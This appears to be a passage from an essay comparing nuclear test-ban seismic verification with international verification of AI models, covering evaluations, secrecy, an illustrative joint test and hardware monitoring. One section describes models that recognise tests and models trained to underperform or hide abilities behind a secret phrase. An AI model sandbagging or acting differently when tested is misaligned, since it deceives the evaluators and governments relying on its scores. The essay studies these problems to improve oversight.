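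In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assess four areas by the harm that cooperation might do. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities in general, advance a rival's in particular, reveal secrets, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

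Their argument about evaluations raises a problem the seismologists never had. A good evaluator knows techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use them to make its own models more useful. Asking a model to think step by step was once such a technique, and some developers now build it into their systems. A joint exercise may also require giving the other side privileged access to models and test systems. By contrast, an American who showed a Soviet colleague how to measure a P-wave revealed nothing about bombs. The risk depends on the subject, and Bucknall and colleagues see little in joint tests for false or biased content. The Network's tests of ordinary safeguards in many languages would probably be safe to share with China, but its hacking tests might not be.

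Staffing is another difference. Private-sector demand for the seismologists' skills was limited, and many stayed with the work for decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An institute that trains a good evaluator may not keep that person for long, let alone for the twenty years Ringdal served the GSE.

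### An explosion and a capability

Governments agree on what nuclear yield is, though they argue about whether the treaty bans the very smallest nuclear experiments. A kiloton is the same in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and a cable next to the bomb can measure the yield. AI evaluators have no comparable unit. In the Network's first joint test, changing only the prompt moved one model's reading score by more than nine points. A treaty on AI would face a further difficulty, because even a perfect measurement of a capability would not settle whether it is dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that some past inspectors, by contrast, only had to establish whether a banned substance was present.

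The nearest thing to a common scale is the time horizon, developed by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, mostly in software (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

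*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at METR's rate. Similarly, seismologists in the 1980s could compare the yields of two explosions at one site better than they could estimate either yield. But a time horizon is an average over many tasks, and the danger may lie in one of them. A government worried about biological weapons would learn little from a model's time horizon on software tasks.

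A deeper problem with the comparison is that seismologists can rule out some explosions. An explosion of a given size in close contact with the rock has to shake the ground, so a quiet recording puts an upper limit on the size of any such explosion. A test of an AI model gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. A model that breaks into a practice computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have been given a poor prompt, broken tools or too little time. A treaty that restricted capabilities would need evidence that a model cannot do something, and no known scientific law connects what a model can do with what it does in a test.

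### Permission and secrecy

Seismic waves cross borders whether or not the tester agrees. Some AI evaluations need almost as little cooperation from the developer. Anyone can test a model with downloadable weights, and METR's figures for November 2026 come from public models. But a model that a company or government keeps to itself gives outsiders nothing comparable to measure. A state might also submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. For this reason, MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from an American research institute that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, treats verifying a model's identity as a separate problem from evaluating it.

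The contrast is not absolute, since small explosions may be detectable only from stations inside the country that sets them off, and Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data after the 2019 accident. But a government cannot switch off stations in neighbouring countries, whereas an evaluator refused access by a company has no comparable outside source of data.

Access does not solve the problem if the evaluator cannot share what it sees. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had a high level of access to Anthropic to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold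 information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether any findings depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

This is better than silence, and the company's reason is plausible. But it leaves other governments in roughly the position they were in over June 2020, when they could study the station recordings but had to take unpublished American intelligence on trust. Most of the evidence for the AI assessment is likewise unpublished and has to be taken on trust. METR adds that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of analysts would be especially useful.

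AI evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer can train a model on published questions and make the test worthless. Seismologists don't have this problem, since publishing a recording doesn't change the next earthquake. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a partial remedy called confidential computing. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that both can read. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test, and protected hardware runs the program and releases only the result. The board warns that this method would probably not withstand every attack by a state.

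Even if it did, evaluators would lose the chance to read what the models had written, which is how people in the Network's exercises found faulty instructions, wrong verdicts by machine judges and badly chosen limits. A system that released only a score would be like the GSE's Level I data without Level II. Before the Network first met, Adan and colleagues suggested a less drastic arrangement, in which a central body could act as a clearing house for information and the most sensitive methods would be restricted to institutes whose governments already share intelligence. That might work among allies, but it would exclude China from the tests that matter most.

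### Twenty years and 3.6 months

The Network took twenty months to get from its first joint test, in November 2024, to its first guidance document, in July 2026. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months throughout that period, they became nearly fifty times as long. Extrapolating that rate over the GSE's twenty years would give a meaningless number. Nuclear explosions were physically the same in 1996 as in 1976, so the seismologists could spend two decades improving their measurement of the same thing.

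But the GSE spent much of its time waiting for governments. It produced its basic design in less than two years, and its first global test lasted two months. The design also survived large changes in technology. Stations sent short measurements for everything and full recordings on request, an arrangement that began with telegrams and still made sense when stations had the internet. An AI group could likewise agree on things that go out of date slowly, such as what an evaluator must record and how another team can check it, and revise the tasks every few months.

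This would solve only part of the problem. MIRI says the science of evaluations is at an early stage and AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. It thinks evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed development. That would be a problem for anyone who wants good evaluations first, as a basis for the agreement.

### Models that recognise a test

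A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Similarly, an AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that current models sometimes write that they think they are being tested, and newer models have shown more signs of this. Researchers cannot yet reliably measure a suspicion that a model does not write down.

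The comparison is closest when a developer deliberately trains a model to do badly in tests. This lowers the model's scores without removing its abilities, just as exploding a bomb in an underground cavity weakens the seismic signal without reducing the bomb's yield. The training would probably cost much less than digging a cavity, and it would leave no truckloads of rock visible to satellites. The comparison breaks down if a model hides an ability without anyone having intended it. In that case, the model may be responding to the test itself, and the developer may be as badly misled as the evaluator. Geologists never had to consider either possibility when monitoring nuclear tests.

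Calibration helped resolve the dispute over Soviet yields because the two governments measured an explosion in a way that did not depend on distant seismic waves. AI evaluators would need models whose true abilities someone knew independently of the test. Researchers can make such models, for example by training a model to solve a certain kind of problem and then training it to fail unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Evaluators would receive a mixture of altered and unaltered models and try to identify the altered ones. Without the unaltered models, an evaluator who suspected every model would get a perfect score.

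A team would need to test many altered models to estimate its miss rate precisely. Suppose it finds the hidden ability in all ten models it tests. A team that misses 26 per cent of such cases would still do this about one time in twenty, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten successes cannot rule out a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. To show that the miss rate was below 5 per cent, the team would need 59 successes in a row.

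Such a trial would usefully measure how well evaluators find a known kind of concealment. The 1988 experiment, with an explosion of known size, helped seismologists estimate the sizes of earlier Soviet tests because the rock under the Kazakh test site was the same for all of them. The trial could not do the same for new models, because a new model is more like a new test site. An ability that researchers hid on purpose may also be easier to find than one that became hidden during ordinary training. A good result would therefore justify more confidence in the evaluators, but only a little more in the next model they cleared.

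### A first global test for AI evaluators: an illustration

Nobody has published a plan for an AI counterpart to GSETT-1, the seismologists' 1984 test. The plan below is hypothetical, and its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | GSETT-1 | Illustrative AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 stations in 37 countries | 20 national teams, including American, Chinese and Indian ones |
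| What they observe | Earthquakes and explosions | Three downloadable models attempting 60 harmless tasks |
| Level I data | At least 13 measurements of each signal | About 20 entries for each attempt |
| Level II data | Not exchanged | Full transcripts, on request |
| Analysis centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Beijing, Singapore, Washington |
| Practice and main phase | 12 days and 49 days | Six weeks and four weeks |

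The organisers choose downloadable models so that no company has to give permission, and publish a digital fingerprint of each file so that every team can check that it has the same one. The tasks are everyday work, such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet from a set of e-mails. They correspond to the earthquakes because they are plentiful and nobody minds sharing the results. Each team has each model attempt every task ten times, for a total of 20 × 3 × 60 × 10 = 36,000 attempts.

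After each attempt, the team sends a Level I record to all three centres. The record lists the model's fingerprint, the task, the settings, the amount of text the model produced, any tool that failed, the score, and whether the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. At 500 characters each, the records total 18 megabytes. The transcripts, at perhaps 0.8 megabytes each, would total about 29 gigabytes.

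In 1984 participants sent only short measurements because telegraph lines were slow. Today the centres could easily receive every transcript, but they would not have time to read them all. Reading 36,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take 12,000 hours, or about a year's work for seven people. The centres therefore request transcripts where teams disagree, a tool failed or a model did something odd. If later tests used sensitive tasks, keeping results separate from transcripts would also let a team report a result without handing over the details.

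Each centre then works alone. It discards attempts it considers faulty and lists the tasks each model can do, meaning those the model completes in at least half of the remaining attempts. With three models and 60 tasks, each centre reaches 180 verdicts. Suppose Singapore lists 90 successes and Beijing lists 72, with 63 on both lists. By the measure the seismologists used, Beijing confirms 70 per cent of Singapore's list and Singapore confirms 87.5 per cent of Beijing's.

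The AI centres can also correct for luck, because they know the total number of verdicts, whereas nobody can count the earthquakes that did not happen. The two centres agree on 63 successes and 81 failures, which is 144 of 180 verdicts, or 80 per cent. If they had given their verdicts at random, at the same rates of 50 and 40 per cent, they would have agreed on

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5

or half of them. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

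κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The organisers then give all three centres the same complete set of records and ask them to repeat the analysis. If kappa rises to 0.9, most of the disagreement came from missing data. If it stays near 0.6, the centres are applying different rules. In 1984 the seismologists could not fully separate these two causes.

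The most useful product might be a table of each team's failures, showing how many records arrived late or in the wrong format, how many attempts used the wrong settings, how often the test environment broke and how many verdicts changed when a person read the transcript. Governments may not like seeing their institutes listed, but the GSE kept national results in appendices that did not need everyone's agreement, and an AI group could do the same. It would have to publish quickly, though. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a report that took a year would describe models that few people still used.

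The test would show whether institutes from rival countries can get the same answer about the same model, how much work that takes and which instructions they misunderstand. Organisers could add a blind trial with altered models to learn how often the teams miss a hidden ability.

It would show almost nothing about compliance with a treaty, because the teams would all know which models they were testing and no one would be hiding one. A government could take part and do very well while keeping a far stronger model in a building that nobody visits. Success at repairing programs also wouldn't show whether evaluators could measure help with a biological weapon, or where a treaty should draw the line. GSETT-1 had similar gaps, since its participants agreed beforehand not to use it to work out how small an explosion the network could detect. But its stations recorded the same kind of waves that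 a secret test would have produced, whereas a secret model produces nothing that these teams could record.

### Monitoring the hardware

The physical traces of a secret model are in the machines that train it. For this reason, Baker and Daley both apply the arms control precedent to computing hardware, and hardware monitoring may resemble seismology more closely than model testing does. The UN Scientific Advisory Board explains why hardware can be monitored. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and the amount has doubled about every six months for a decade. The equipment fills large buildings and uses a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations they perform. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so there are few places where new ones can be made unnoticed.

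Hardware monitors would also have a unit that everyone accepts, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on a book's website that cites the partial test ban of 1963 as a precedent, uses this unit. It would leave runs below 10²² operations free of oversight and provide for runs above 10²⁴ as exceptions under international supervision. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ operations then takes

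10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds of chip time

or about 29,000 days. A thousand chips could do it in a month. For a run of 10²² operations, ten chips would be enough.

The largest training runs, like the largest explosions, are hard to hide. But ten chips, or even a thousand, could go unnoticed among the ordinary work of a commercial data centre, as a small explosion can among earthquakes and quarry blasts. A treaty with a low threshold would need much more intrusive monitoring than watching power lines.

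Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a basic design for checking what a data centre's computers are doing. The operator declares what the computers are doing, and the other side checks the declaration with devices fitted outside the chips, for example on the network cables, and with a separate group of computers from which very little information can leave. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Engineers could use parts already on the market to build small versions realistic enough to be worth testing.

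One strong objection is that computation is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, after three years a run just under the limit could produce what had once required eight times the limit. Seismologists had to correct for the rock at each test site, but the rock did not change every year. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities by using more computing power on each answer, with no new training run to detect. He defends monitoring large training runs in the near term, and only as a warning sign.

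Evaders could also rent computers in another country or divide a run among several companies. Many chips are already in places that nobody tracks, as the Center for Humane Technology's guests acknowledged. China is trying to build its own supply chain, which would weaken any scheme that relied on one manufacturer.

Espionage is another problem. Records detailed enough to prove what a data centre did not do may also reveal how a company trains its models, or which buildings do military work. Daley expects a state that fears spying to release less data, which will make the other side less certain and lead it to demand more access. That demand will make the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis could make this worse, because the same tools that find a violation can extract other secrets from old records. He therefore wants a system whose compliance data are technically separable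 from everything else, but admits that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined state. Experts also disagree about monitoring devices built into the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board heard estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

The comparison with seismology is also limited. Satellites may find a data centre, but they cannot show whether it is being used for medical research or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors need declarations, inventories and access to the building to establish that, which is how the IAEA works. Krawec considers compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware a sound idea but unlikely in the short term, because no organisation has the power to demand them. Hardware, like an explosion, can be physically measured, but measuring it requires much more cooperation than putting a seismometer in a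 neighbouring country.

Hardware monitoring also provides different information from evaluation. It might show that someone carried out a large training run, but only a test of the resulting model could show what the model can do. The test-ban network divides the work similarly, with seismic stations detecting an explosion and radioactive xenon sometimes showing that it was nuclear. The second step would be harder for AI, because xenon sometimes leaks out by itself, whereas evaluators would need someone to give them access to the model.

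Another advantage of hardware for a group modelled on the GSE is that, according to Bucknall and colleagues, research on verification is less risky for rivals to share than evaluations. They warn that a participant could still build a secret weakness into a jointly designed system, and suggest developing it in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws. However, few people are available to do this work. The Berkeley participants found that China had a small but growing community working on AI safety, and essentially nobody working on the verification of AI treaties.
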